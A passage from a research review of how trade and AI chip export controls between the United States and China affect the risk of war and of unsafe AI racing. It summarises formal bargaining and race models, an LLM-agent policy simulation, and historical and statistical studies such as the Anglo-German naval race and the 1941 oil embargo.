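| Commercial peace | Falls while trade flows, because war looks less likely and domestic chips less urgent | Buyer gains compute; seller gains money for research | Easier |
| Realism | Stays high in the dependent country, which wants its own supply | Trade helps the buyer catch up, so the seller restricts it | Hard at any level of trade |
| Trade expectations | Falls if access looks secure; rises if a cut-off looks likely, even before it happens | Buyer gains while access lasts and loses after a cut-off | Easier if access looks secure, harder if it doesn't |
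| Weaponised interdependence | Rises in any country that suffers or fears a cut-off | Target loses at first, then recovers as far as it finds substitutes | Harder, since each side looks for leverage |
| Strategic assets | Governments spend more on chips than firms would | A sale strengthens the seller's chip industry and the buyer's whole economy | No clear prediction |

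## Formal models of trade, war and AI racing

Economists have modelled how trade changes the risk of war, and other researchers have modelled how competition erodes safety in an AI race. Neither group of models includes both trade and AI, so applying them to chips takes extra assumptions. They are mainly useful for estimating how large the effects are. For example, if cutting off trade both weakens a rival and makes it more hostile, a model can give the point at which the added hostility cancels the benefit.

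### Why talks can fail when war is costly

War destroys things that both sides value, so two countries in a dispute could nearly always do better by agreeing on a concession. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, explain why their talks may fail anyway. Each leader privately knows how much a war would hurt their own side, and has a reason to understate it, because a leader who seems willing to fight can demand a larger concession.

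The public part of that cost is the opportunity cost of war (OCW), which depends on a country's real consumption, $C$:

$$\text{OCW} = \log C(\text{peace}) - \log C(\text{war})$$

If war would cut consumption from 100 to 86.6, the opportunity cost is 0.144, which Mayer and colleagues would report as 14.4%. A leader's true cost, $U$, is lower than this by an amount only the leader knows. The difference might reflect hopes of victory or the prestige of fighting.

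In the best bargaining procedure open to the two leaders, each announces a cost of war. If the announced costs add up to more than zero, the dispute ends peacefully and the leader who announced the higher cost concedes half the difference. Otherwise the talks collapse and war follows. Leader 1 does best by announcing

$$a_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}U_1 + \tfrac{1}{12}\text{OCW}_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\text{OCW}_2,$$

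and leader 2 by announcing the mirror image. Adding the two announcements shows that talks succeed only if

$$U_1 + U_2 > \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{OCW}_1 + \text{OCW}_2).$$

Suppose each country has an opportunity cost of 10, but the true cost of war is 4 for the first leader and 0 for the second. They announce costs of 1 and about −1.7. The sum is negative, so they fight, although the war costs them a combined 4 and a concession of 2 would have left both better off.

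Mayer and colleagues assume that the leaders' private assessments are spread evenly over a range whose width depends on a parameter $\eta$. The chance of a peaceful settlement is then

$$s = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{OCW}_1 + \text{OCW}_2}{\eta}\right)^2\right).$$

As in the commercial peace theory, more trade raises the two countries' joint opportunity cost of war (OCW), which makes talks more likely to succeed. When talks succeed, country 1 concedes $(\text{OCW}_1 - \text{OCW}_2)/2$ on average, so the country that depends more on trade makes concessions to keep the peace.

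A country that reduces its dependence therefore bargains from a stronger position but weakens the restraint on both sides. If the two countries' opportunity costs are 10 and 6, and $\eta = 16$, peace is certain and the first country concedes 2. If it trades less and so lowers its opportunity cost to 7, it concedes only 0.5, but the chance of peace falls to $(13/16)^2$, or 66%.

(A sentence in the paper's introduction has the sign wrong. It lists the probability of escalation among the things that increase with the joint opportunity cost. The formula, the abstract and the simulations all have escalation becoming less likely as that cost rises.)

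### The best tariff on Chinese goods

Mayer and colleagues used trade data for 1995 to 2020 and assumed a conventional war between the United States and China that cuts output by 13% in both countries and disrupts their trade with each other and with everyone else. The opportunity cost of war for the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption. Trade added about 1.3 points to that restraint on war, less than a tenth of the total, and the assumed damage to production accounted for most of the rest.

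Trade had more effect on bargaining power. In the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. By 2015 these concessions had effectively vanished, because the United States depended more on Chinese goods.

Mayer and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the United States had raised the cost of importing from China above its 2018 level. A 25% increase cuts Chinese exports to the United States to about a third and lowers the chance of a peaceful settlement by about 3 percentage points. This takes only a small fall in the joint cost, for example from 28.8 to 28.4, which lowers the chance of peace from 100% to 97%.

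A large importer can gain from a moderate tariff, because its foreign suppliers lower their prices to keep selling. In the simulation, the best additional tariff would be 13% if war were impossible, but it is only 8% with the risk of war.

The case for decoupling is stronger when peace is already fragile, because a country that may well have to fight gains more from making war less costly. In the simulations, decoupling brings geopolitical gains once the chance of a peaceful settlement is 70% or lower. The best tariff returns to 13% only when that chance falls below 60%.

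These figures are less reliable than they look because the model limits how likely war can be. Mayer and colleagues require $\eta$ to be less than 4/3 of the joint opportunity cost, so that war always leaves the two countries worse off in total. This keeps the chance of peace above $(3/4)^2$, or about 56%. The 60% threshold is therefore close to the lowest chance of peace the model allows, and the model doesn't cover the case where a crisis over Taiwan would more likely than not end in war.

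The result also depends on the starting point. Nobody can observe $\eta$ directly, so Mayer and colleagues chose the value at which peace was only just certain in 2018. From there, any loss of trade creates some risk of war. If the joint cost had been well above $\eta$, a modest tariff would have created no risk, and the best tariff would probably have been close to 13%. The direction of the effect is more credible than the 8% figure.

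By this calculation, losing Nvidia's sales in China would hardly change the chance of war, because they are tiny beside either country's total consumption. But if leaders expect AI to transform their economies, the price of the chips would understate what they stand to lose. The model also treats all other countries as neutral, which leaves out Taiwan, where a war could cut off both sides' supply of advanced chips whether or not they had been trading with each other.

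One extension is relevant to the realist worry that chips strengthen China's armed forces. If both sides know each other's military strength in advance, the stronger one gets larger concessions, but the chance of peace stays the same because victory only moves a prize from one country to the other. Selling chips could then reduce US bargaining power somewhat without making war more likely. But the extension covers a single dispute with fixed forces, while realists worry about a balance of power that shifts over years, when the declining side may prefer to fight early.

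### Ukraine's decoupling and the threat of sanctions

Ukraine halved its imports from Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) applied the same bargaining model to the two countries. They found that this decoupling reduced what Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly 2% of its consumption, but raised the probability of war by more than 5 percentage points.

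This applies the model but doesn't test it. Mayer and colleagues set the chance of peace at 100% for 1995, just after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and derived the later probabilities from changes in trade. Even after the decoupling, the modelled chance of peace was 94% in 2021, the year before the full-scale invasion. A war with a 6% chance can still happen, but the model explains little of why Russia attacked.

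The results on sanctions are more useful for thinking about chip controls. If Western governments had credibly threatened in 2021 to respond to a Russian invasion with the sanctions they adopted in 2022, the chance of peace would have risen to 97.5%. Threatening the broader 2024 package would have raised it to almost 100%. Imposing the same sanctions whether or not Russia invaded would have slightly lowered the chance of peace, because Russia would already have lost the trade and would have had less to lose by attacking.

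By this reasoning, the United States would deter China better by allowing chip sales and threatening to end them than by banning them, because it can't threaten a ban that is already in place. This agrees with Copeland's emphasis on expected future trade, but it concerns only deterrence, not holding back Chinese AI. The result may also be weaker for China than for Russia, because Mayer and colleagues assume that the war does almost no damage to Russia's economy, which makes trade an unusually large part of what Russia has to lose.

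### Racing with less safety

Two countries can also endanger each other without fighting, if they skimp on safety to build powerful AI first. Most later work on this problem starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In it, several teams compete. Each has some capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

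Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth $s(1 - e)$ to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is worth almost $s - \Delta$. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

$$s(1 - e) \geq s - \Delta, \quad\text{or}\quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

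The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number $\mu$, which represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The risk at a given lead doesn't depend on $\mu$, but a higher $\mu$ makes large leads more common and so lowers the average risk.

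The paper does not model chips or trade. The illustration below assumes that the United States is ahead, that export controls widen its lead, and that chip sales to China narrow it. The numbers are invented, with $\mu = 1$.

| Case | Lead ($\Delta$) | Enmity ($e$) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Controls widen the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
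| Controls also raise enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| China then catches up, but enmity stays high | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Sales narrow the lead instead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sales also lower enmity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The risk depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity. In the second row, controls have increased the lead by half, so they reduce the risk as long as enmity rises by less than half, to below 0.75. Sales that halve the lead reduce the risk only if they cut enmity by more than half. Neither policy is safer in general, and nobody has measured enmity on a scale that would show which condition holds.

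The fourth row is probably the most worrying for supporters of controls. A lead that depends on denying China chips may shrink as China develops its own, while resentment of the controls could last. The race would then be more dangerous than if the United States had never imposed controls, unless the decisive period came before China caught up. The illustration depends on the United States being ahead. If China led, denying it chips would narrow the gap and raise the risk.

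Armstrong and colleagues leave out much that matters for chips. They treat the lead and enmity as independent, although an export control changes both. In their model, each team chooses once and can't adjust later. They also cap enmity at 1, so no team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

### How much rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, their formulas give zero risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 42%, because a team that is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 56%.

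Governments that track chip shipments learn roughly how much compute their rivals have, so according to this model, tracking could do harm. But any agreement to limit AI would need some way of checking what the other side is doing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more favourable view of transparency by modelling the race over time. Two firms, which they note could also represent countries such as the United States and China, develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

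Let $\pi$ be a firm's profit, $t$ the level that both have reached and $\lambda(t)$ the rate at which disaster strikes there. With the rival's technology held still, a firm does best to stop once

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial t_i} \leq \lambda(t),$$

that is, once the percentage gain in profit from a little more development is no larger than the added risk. If another month would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm carries on. If it would raise them by only 1%, the firm wants to stop, provided that its rival stops too.

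When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond this point. A firm can stop first because it knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. But if the firms find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Trust also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that would each like to stop immediately but suspect the other may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or keep racing until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, an endless race between two rational firms is very unlikely. At intermediate levels, detecting slightly faster that a rival has stopped can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof than stop first.

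The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. A team that knows how far behind a rival is may be tempted to cut corners, while a team that knows its rival has stopped can safely stop too. Data on chip sales would reveal both kinds of information to some extent. Washington may lose some of this information if the trade is cut off, since it can probably learn more about chips that American companies sell or rent to Chinese customers than about chips that Huawei makes in China.

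Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't start again. But a government that halted AI training would still have its data centres and could restart within days, so each side would have to keep watching the other long after both had stopped. They also assume that both firms develop at the same speed, so their model can't show what happens when one side has far fewer chips.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some idea of how a laggard might behave. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and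 the players' attitudes to risk all helped to drive unsafe choices. This is some evidence against the part of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which a large enough lead discourages the laggard from taking risks. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, and a government would have advisers and months to think.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

People who want the United States to race often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases several risks for the country that does it, makes its opponent more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than supporters think. If they are right, racing is not always the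 better choice, and the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for two self-interested states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. (Two authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.) Each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses and takes full precautions. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, each state loses $C$, which can be much larger than 1.

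A state does better to pause, given that its rival is pausing, if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1 - s}\bigl(1 - \exp(-B)\bigr)(1 - P) - 1.$$

Here $s = 0.85$ is the safety level of a state that races, and $P$ is the state's chance of winning if both pause, which rises with its lead in capability. $B = (1 - s)/\sigma$ measures how much racing improves its odds, where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The condition is harder to meet when the state is more likely to lose, because it then has more to gain from racing.

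Putting numbers into their formulas, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, gives the lowest cost of disaster at which each state would pause:

| Gap in capability | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Leader, even if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 |

When the two are level, both race if a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Corin Katzke, Gideon Futerman and Robin Young had already argued that the AI race is a trust dilemma, as in the middle case, and not a prisoner's dilemma.

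A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. At a gap of 0.2, the leader will pause alone if a disaster would cost at least 1.4, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's hope that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down. But the laggard will join a pause only if the cost is at least 3.6. Between those values, the leader holds back while the laggard races to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If export controls widen the gap, they may make American restraint more likely but a joint moratorium harder to reach.

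Roussel and colleagues don't include trade in their model, but it could help by lowering $W$. A country that expects to buy the benefits of superintelligence from the winner has less to fear from losing. If this expectation reduced $W$ from 1 to 0.7, then at a gap of 0.1 the laggard would accept a pause at a cost of about 1.7 instead of 2.8. Promising China future access to AI services might therefore do more for a moratorium than selling it chips now, if China believed the promise.

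The model favors moratoriums by assuming that a pause removes all risk of disaster and still lets one side go on to win safely. If even careful development carried some risk, pausing would offer less and the thresholds would probably be higher. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state chooses once, behaves as a single rational actor and knows the true cost of disaster.

That last assumption matters most in practice, because governments act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost is rising, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. In one poll, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. But public worry doesn't show what governments would give up to avoid a disaster. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and its allies, while the model requires both sides to be worried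 enough. If China is behind, its leaders' beliefs matter most.

### A simulation of the 2022 chip controls

Equations like these treat each country as a single decision-maker. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead used AI models to simulate 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, AI laboratories in both countries, Chinese chipmakers, TSMC, foreign makers of chipmaking equipment and the European Union. Each AI agent received a record of what its actor had done and wanted. The researchers ran the simulation with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

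The agents first spent ten rounds trying to persuade each other, but they changed their stance in only 1 of 370 opportunities with DeepSeek-V3 and 13 of 390 with Qwen2.5-72B. Their positions followed commercial interest more than nationality. American political actors wanted to expand the controls, while chip companies and AI laboratories in both countries wanted looser limits. The agent playing China's government preferred to keep the controls because the controls justified its drive for self-reliance.

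Le and colleagues then let the agents propose joint projects. Over six rounds, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. One group planned factories and supply agreements that excluded China, while the other planned Chinese chip funds, one of them worth $50 billion. American and Chinese companies that had wanted the same policy still invested on opposite sides.

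When the researchers instead told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both sides. The agents proposed a class of less powerful chips that both sides could verify and trade freely, joint research on older chips, and an exchange of compute for safety commitments. They did not offer to trade the most advanced technology.

Le and colleagues rightly attribute the contrast to the instruction. Readers can't conclude from the zero that cooperation was impossible, or from the 37 that real governments would agree if someone made them negotiate. The agents may also have been repeating history, since both models were trained on material from after 2022, which probably covered the export controls, China's response and the rival subsidy programmes that followed.

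The wider benchmark results are another reason for caution. Le and colleagues tested how well AI models could predict whether a policy would help or harm the actors it affected. A single model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Separate agents scored 0.65, and 0.70 after three rounds of communication.

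## Statistical and historical studies of trade between rivals

It is hard to establish whether trade has restrained war, because politics affects both. Friendly governments sign trade agreements and rarely fight, while hostile ones put up trade barriers long before a war, so a correlation between trade and peace may only reflect good relations. *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025) combines data on alliances, wars, trade and strategic rivalries from 1950 to 2019. It finds that seeing each other as military threats can significantly reduce trade between two countries, separately from the effect of war itself. Geography biases the correlation in the opposite direction, because neighbours trade more and also have more to fight over.

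In the 1990s, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that traded more with each other fought less, while Katherine Barbieri found that they fought more. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2007), in *Make Trade not War?*, pointed out that Barbieri hadn't controlled for distance and that neither side had accounted for war and trade affecting each other. In their data for 1950 to 2000, two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with everyone else, because each could then do without the other's trade. They estimated that thirty years of globalisation had raised the probability of conflict by about 20% for countries less than 1,000 km apart and had hardly changed it for distant ones. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun later found that openness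 to global trade also promotes peace, especially between distant countries.

This disagreement matters for "friendshoring", the policy of moving supply chains to allied countries. If Martin and colleagues are right, the United States would have less to lose from a war with China once it bought the same goods elsewhere, even if its total trade didn't fall.

### Air freight as a natural experiment

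To separate trade from politics, researchers need something that changed trade between two countries for reasons unrelated to how well they got on. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air freight, with data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Long-range jets and dedicated cargo planes made flying goods much cheaper over this period, but some pairs gained far more than others.

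Christopher Meissner, who co-wrote the study, and Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) give two examples in CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 km through the Suez Canal, while a plane flies less than 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes made little difference to their trade. No government chose these distances for political reasons, so the researchers could look at the part of each pair's trade growth that came from cheaper flying and ask whether conflict fell where that part was largest. Feyrer's *Trade and Income* (2009) had used the same contrast between air and sea routes to study whether trade makes countries richer.

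Feng and colleagues found that doubling trade between two countries reduces the probability of militarised conflict between them by roughly 30%. If a pair had a 2% chance of a clash in a given year, doubling their trade would lower it to 1.4%. The conflicts that did occur were also less intense. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, and China was among the countries whose risk fell most.

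The result also held when tested using a sudden change in flight routes. In 1985 the Soviet Union began opening its airspace, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia, and trade between the affected countries rose sharply. This test is reassuring because the change has a definite date, whereas the general growth of air freight coincided with decolonisation, the end of the Cold War and much else.

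More trade between two countries made their governments less likely to regard each other as competitors and threatening enemies, a relationship called strategic rivalry. Fear of the other side turns AI development into a race, so this result is the best statistical evidence that trade could reduce the effort each side puts into the race as well as the risk of war.

The method works only if aircraft affected conflict through trade alone. Jets also carried students, tourists and business travellers, and personal contact may have softened hostility. They carried troops too, which would have the opposite effect. Feng and colleagues report that the result survives a wide range of checks on this assumption, so the problem casts more doubt on the exact size of the effect than on its direction. The estimate also comes mainly from countries whose trade aviation changed a lot. Ships sail fairly directly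 between Shanghai and Los Angeles, so trade between the United States and China probably contributed little to the estimate.

An average over all goods may be a poor guide to chips in any case. Suppose each doubling of trade has the same effect. If $T$ is the amount of trade, the probability of conflict is then proportional to

$$T^{\log_2 0.7} \approx T^{-0.51}.$$

*Microchips and sneakers* (Zeng 2024) notes that trade between the United States and China grew more than a hundredfold from 1980 to 2010. This formula implies that such growth should have cut the risk of conflict by about 90%, yet the two countries have since become more hostile. Other things changed too, but Zeng suggests that trade is part of the explanation, because a country can turn its gains from trade into military power. A government may accept a temporary loss of trade if fighting would win it a lasting political gain,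 and richer countries are better able to enforce such gains. Using a new measure of how well countries convert trade into power, Zeng found that trade in strategic goods does less to prevent conflict as the weaker side gets better at that conversion. Flores (2020) similarly found that the content of trade, including how easily each country could replace the other as a supplier or customer, helps explain conflict.

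Chips are an extreme case on both counts, so selling them probably reduces conflict less than selling shoes does. This kind of data also captures Nvidia's sales poorly, because a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to a Chinese customer generally appears in customs records as trade between Taiwan and China, even though much of the money goes to an American company.

The reason trade reduces conflict is also uncertain. The usual explanation is that war would end the trade, but *The paradox of wartime commerce* (Grinberg, 2026) points out that it often doesn't. In most great-power wars since 1854, enemies continued some trade. Britain let companies export machine guns to its enemies at the start of the First World War, and Russian gas flowed through Ukraine until January 2025. Governments try to keep the trade that helps their own economy more than the enemy's army. In a war over Taiwan,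 sales of advanced chips would be among the first to stop, while much ordinary trade might continue. The bargaining model of Mayer and colleagues may therefore overstate how much commerce the United States and China would lose.

Meissner and Luck conclude that broad efforts to decouple would, on average, make conflict more likely, but they accept that narrow measures to reduce dangerous dependencies can make sense. Supporters of chip controls could agree with both points, since they usually describe the controls as narrow.

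### Economic pressure in place of military pressure

Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, studied how governments act toward each other when they aren't fighting. They corrected errors in a large database of events from news reports by using a second database that people had checked. For each pair of countries in each month, they divided hostility into fighting, military posture, hostility related to sanctions and trade, and routine diplomacy.

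Aizenman and colleagues find that governments increasingly used economic coercion in place of military confrontation over the past decade. When each pair of countries was weighted by its trade, the share of hostility connected with sanctions nearly doubled. In their paper's introduction, reproduced in Econbrowser's *Quantifying Trade Destruction from Bombs & Bullets vs. Taxes and Sanctions*, they describe the US–China confrontation as "overwhelmingly economic". Fighting and economic hostility both reduced trade substantially, and retaliation added to the losses for several months. Diplomatic protests were far more common but had no effect on trade. Aizenman and colleagues estimate that worsening relations since 2015 have put $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. The estimate does not account for trade that moved to other partners, so the net loss is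 smaller.

The evidence that economic coercion is replacing military threats is weaker than the evidence that economic coercion is growing. A larger economic share of hostility doesn't show that the same disputes would otherwise have led to military threats. Weighting by trade also gives the United States and China a large influence over the average, so part of the global shift may reflect their trade war.

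Still, the pattern fits the idea that trading partners express their disputes through trade measures. It also limits what the 30% figure shows, because a study of military conflict counts a year without such conflict as peaceful, even if Washington bans chip exports and Beijing withholds minerals that year.

### Chokepoints and the silicon shield

Pham and Scholten argue that for chips the volume of trade matters less than what is traded. Their study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), compared international crises using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome, in this case escalation. They conclude that global value chains, in which firms in several countries each supply part of a product, generally discourage escalation.

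This method identifies combinations of conditions but doesn't estimate effect sizes, so the study offers nothing comparable to the 30% figure. Companies also prefer to build complicated supply chains among countries they expect to stay at peace, which could produce the same pattern even if the chains did nothing to keep the peace, and the study has no equivalent of the air routes to rule this out. Because it starts from crises, it also misses disputes that trade kept from becoming crises. The argument about chips therefore depends more on its logic and the accompanying case study of Taiwan than on the comparison of crises.

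The older version of the argument, the "silicon shield", holds that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from invasion. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, recalls that it originally concerned the United States, which was expected to defend Taiwan's chips as it had defended Kuwait's oil. By 2021 China depended on Taiwanese chips too, which might also deter it from invading. This led to a proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded.

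Pham and Scholten think such a threat is hardly necessary, because the factories would be useless to an invader. Japan could seize oil fields in 1941 and pump the oil, but a Chinese army that captured TSMC's factories would need replacement parts and support from ASML, Japanese chemicals and American design software, and the suppliers would refuse to provide them. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly prepared a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

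The argument is strongest for an invasion meant to capture Taiwan's chip industry, but China's leaders want the island for other reasons. Picarsic (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, warns that Beijing may seek reunification through political and economic influence without landing troops. If it succeeded, the factories might keep running under a government friendlier to Beijing. Picarsic wants the United States to diversify its chip supply so that it doesn't depend on Taiwan alone. Pham and Scholten reply that chokepoints could deter such pressure too, if governments made clear in advance what would trigger retaliation. That is hard to do, because China could increase the pressure in steps too small to justify cutting off its chip industry.

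Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, rejects the American half of the shield argument, that chips are a reason for the United States to defend Taiwan. Pham and Scholten themselves fear that the United States will be less willing to defend the island once American factories can make enough chips. They support TSMC's factories in Arizona as a hedge but oppose copying the whole supply chain there.

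Export controls also change who would lose most from the destruction of TSMC. American AI companies depend on it for nearly all their best chips. To the extent that controls keep those chips out of China, Chinese AI companies have less to lose. A Chinese leader who feared falling behind in AI might see some benefit in destroying the factories. China would still lose many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan and much of its other trade, so this motive alone probably wouldn't lead to war. But the motive grows stronger the more both governments believe that AI will decide their rivalry.

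Even if trade dependence deters war, it worsens the race by driving China to make its own chips. Pham and Scholten want controls that cover only technology with direct military uses and that expire unless renewed. Such controls might make China's drive for self-sufficiency less urgent, but they are unlikely to end it.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

The standard objection to the theory that trade makes war less likely is that Britain and Germany traded heavily and still fought each other in 1914. In *Trading on Preconceptions*, Gartzke and Lupu argue that the war was not a failure of economic interdependence. It began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were less integrated into the world economy than the western powers, and alliances then drew the other countries in. The western powers had settled several earlier crises without fighting.

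The naval race that preceded the war is a better comparison for AI. In *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, Bonfatti and O'Rourke follow the historian Avner Offer in tracing the race partly to trade. As Germany industrialised, it needed more foreign food and raw materials, and 74% of these imports came by sea, where the British navy could stop them. In 1898 Germany began building a fleet that could match Britain's in the waters between the two countries. Britain also depended on imports and considered control of the sea essential, so it built more ships than Germany and came to see Germany as its main enemy.

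Britain and Germany kept trading throughout their naval race. The race began without a British blockade because Germany was reacting to what Britain could do in a future war. China similarly depends on supplies that a stronger rival can cut off, and its attempt to escape that dependence looks threatening to the rival. The naval case is therefore evidence that continuing to sell chips to China would not by itself stop it from building its own.

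The naval race differed in that a German fleet strong enough to break a blockade could also have starved Britain, so neither country could be safe without endangering the other. A Chinese chip industry would take customers from Nvidia and strengthen China's army, but it wouldn't stop American companies from getting chips. In principle, both countries could have a secure supply, so the race for self-sufficiency should be less dangerous than the race for battleships. But they couldn't both be secure in a race for superintelligence if whoever builds it first can dominate the other. Chips are also harder to count than battleships were, because outsiders can only estimate how many working chips Huawei gets from each wafer.

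*Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, which compares Germany in 1914 with China in 2014, warns that governments acting on an imperfect analogy can bring about the hostility they expect. The same could happen if the US and China treated AI as a repeat of the Anglo-German naval race.

### The oil embargo on Japan

Critics of chip controls often mention 1941, when the United States stopped selling oil to Japan and Japan attacked within months. Just before the war, Japan produced only about a fifth of the crude oil it used. The United States had supplied two thirds of Japan's oil in 1936. Well before the embargo, a group of Japanese officers had concluded that a country relying on others for war materials was sure to lose. Their search for self-sufficiency contributed to the invasions of Manchuria in 1931 and China in 1937, but the war in China made Japan need even more from abroad.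 The United States responded by restricting exports of scrap iron, steel and aviation fuel from 1940 and then oil in July 1941.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke built a model to explain why a weaker but rising power might strike first. A rising power normally has reason to wait, because its position is improving. That changes if it depends more each year on imports that the leading power can block in wartime, since its military position may get worse even as its economy grows. The leading power can't solve this by promising generous treatment later, because nothing would force it to keep the promise.

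Suppose the two countries dispute something worth 100 over time, of which 10 is available now and 90 later. War destroys a tenth of the total, and the winner takes the rest. The rising power has a 40% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.4 × 90 = 36 to it. If growing dependence will reduce its chance to 25%, it can expect only 0.25 × 81, or about 20, from later bargaining. Even if the leader hands over all of the 10 available now, waiting is worth only 30, so the rising power attacks. If its chance stayed at 40%, waiting could be worth 42, and the leader could buy peace. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the costs of armies and of the blockade to consumers.)

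In the model, the leader can sometimes do best by giving up its ability to blockade, because this removes the rival's reason to strike early. But this works only if the rival isn't catching up too fast, since otherwise the leader would give up its advantage just when it needed it most. Copeland's advice to assure China of its chip supply therefore makes more sense if China is catching up slowly.

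In *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, a short University of Exeter article on their research, Bonfatti and O'Rourke suggest that China's vulnerability is more worrying than America's. They were thinking mainly of shipping lanes. Chips resemble oil in 1941 in some ways, since in both cases the United States tightened restrictions in stages and the buyer stockpiled and tried to become self-sufficient. Franklin Roosevelt hadn't intended a complete oil embargo, but the officials who administered the restrictions imposed one. Chip controls also operate through licensing decisions, so China may face a harsher policy than the president meant to adopt.

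Japan's situation was much more urgent, though. It was already fighting a large war that used up fuel, and it could capture oil fields. China isn't fighting such a war, its installed chips keep working, and it can't capture the chip supply chain. It can also buy weaker chips legally or make its own. An embargo that leaves a country these options is more likely to produce a crash industrial programme than an attack. Nuclear weapons also make an attack on the United States far riskier than it was for Japan.

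Bonfatti and O'Rourke say that wars between leading powers are too rare for a statistical test of their model, and they don't claim that it fully explains any of these wars. The embargo shows that a cut-off can contribute to war when the target is already expanding by force, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

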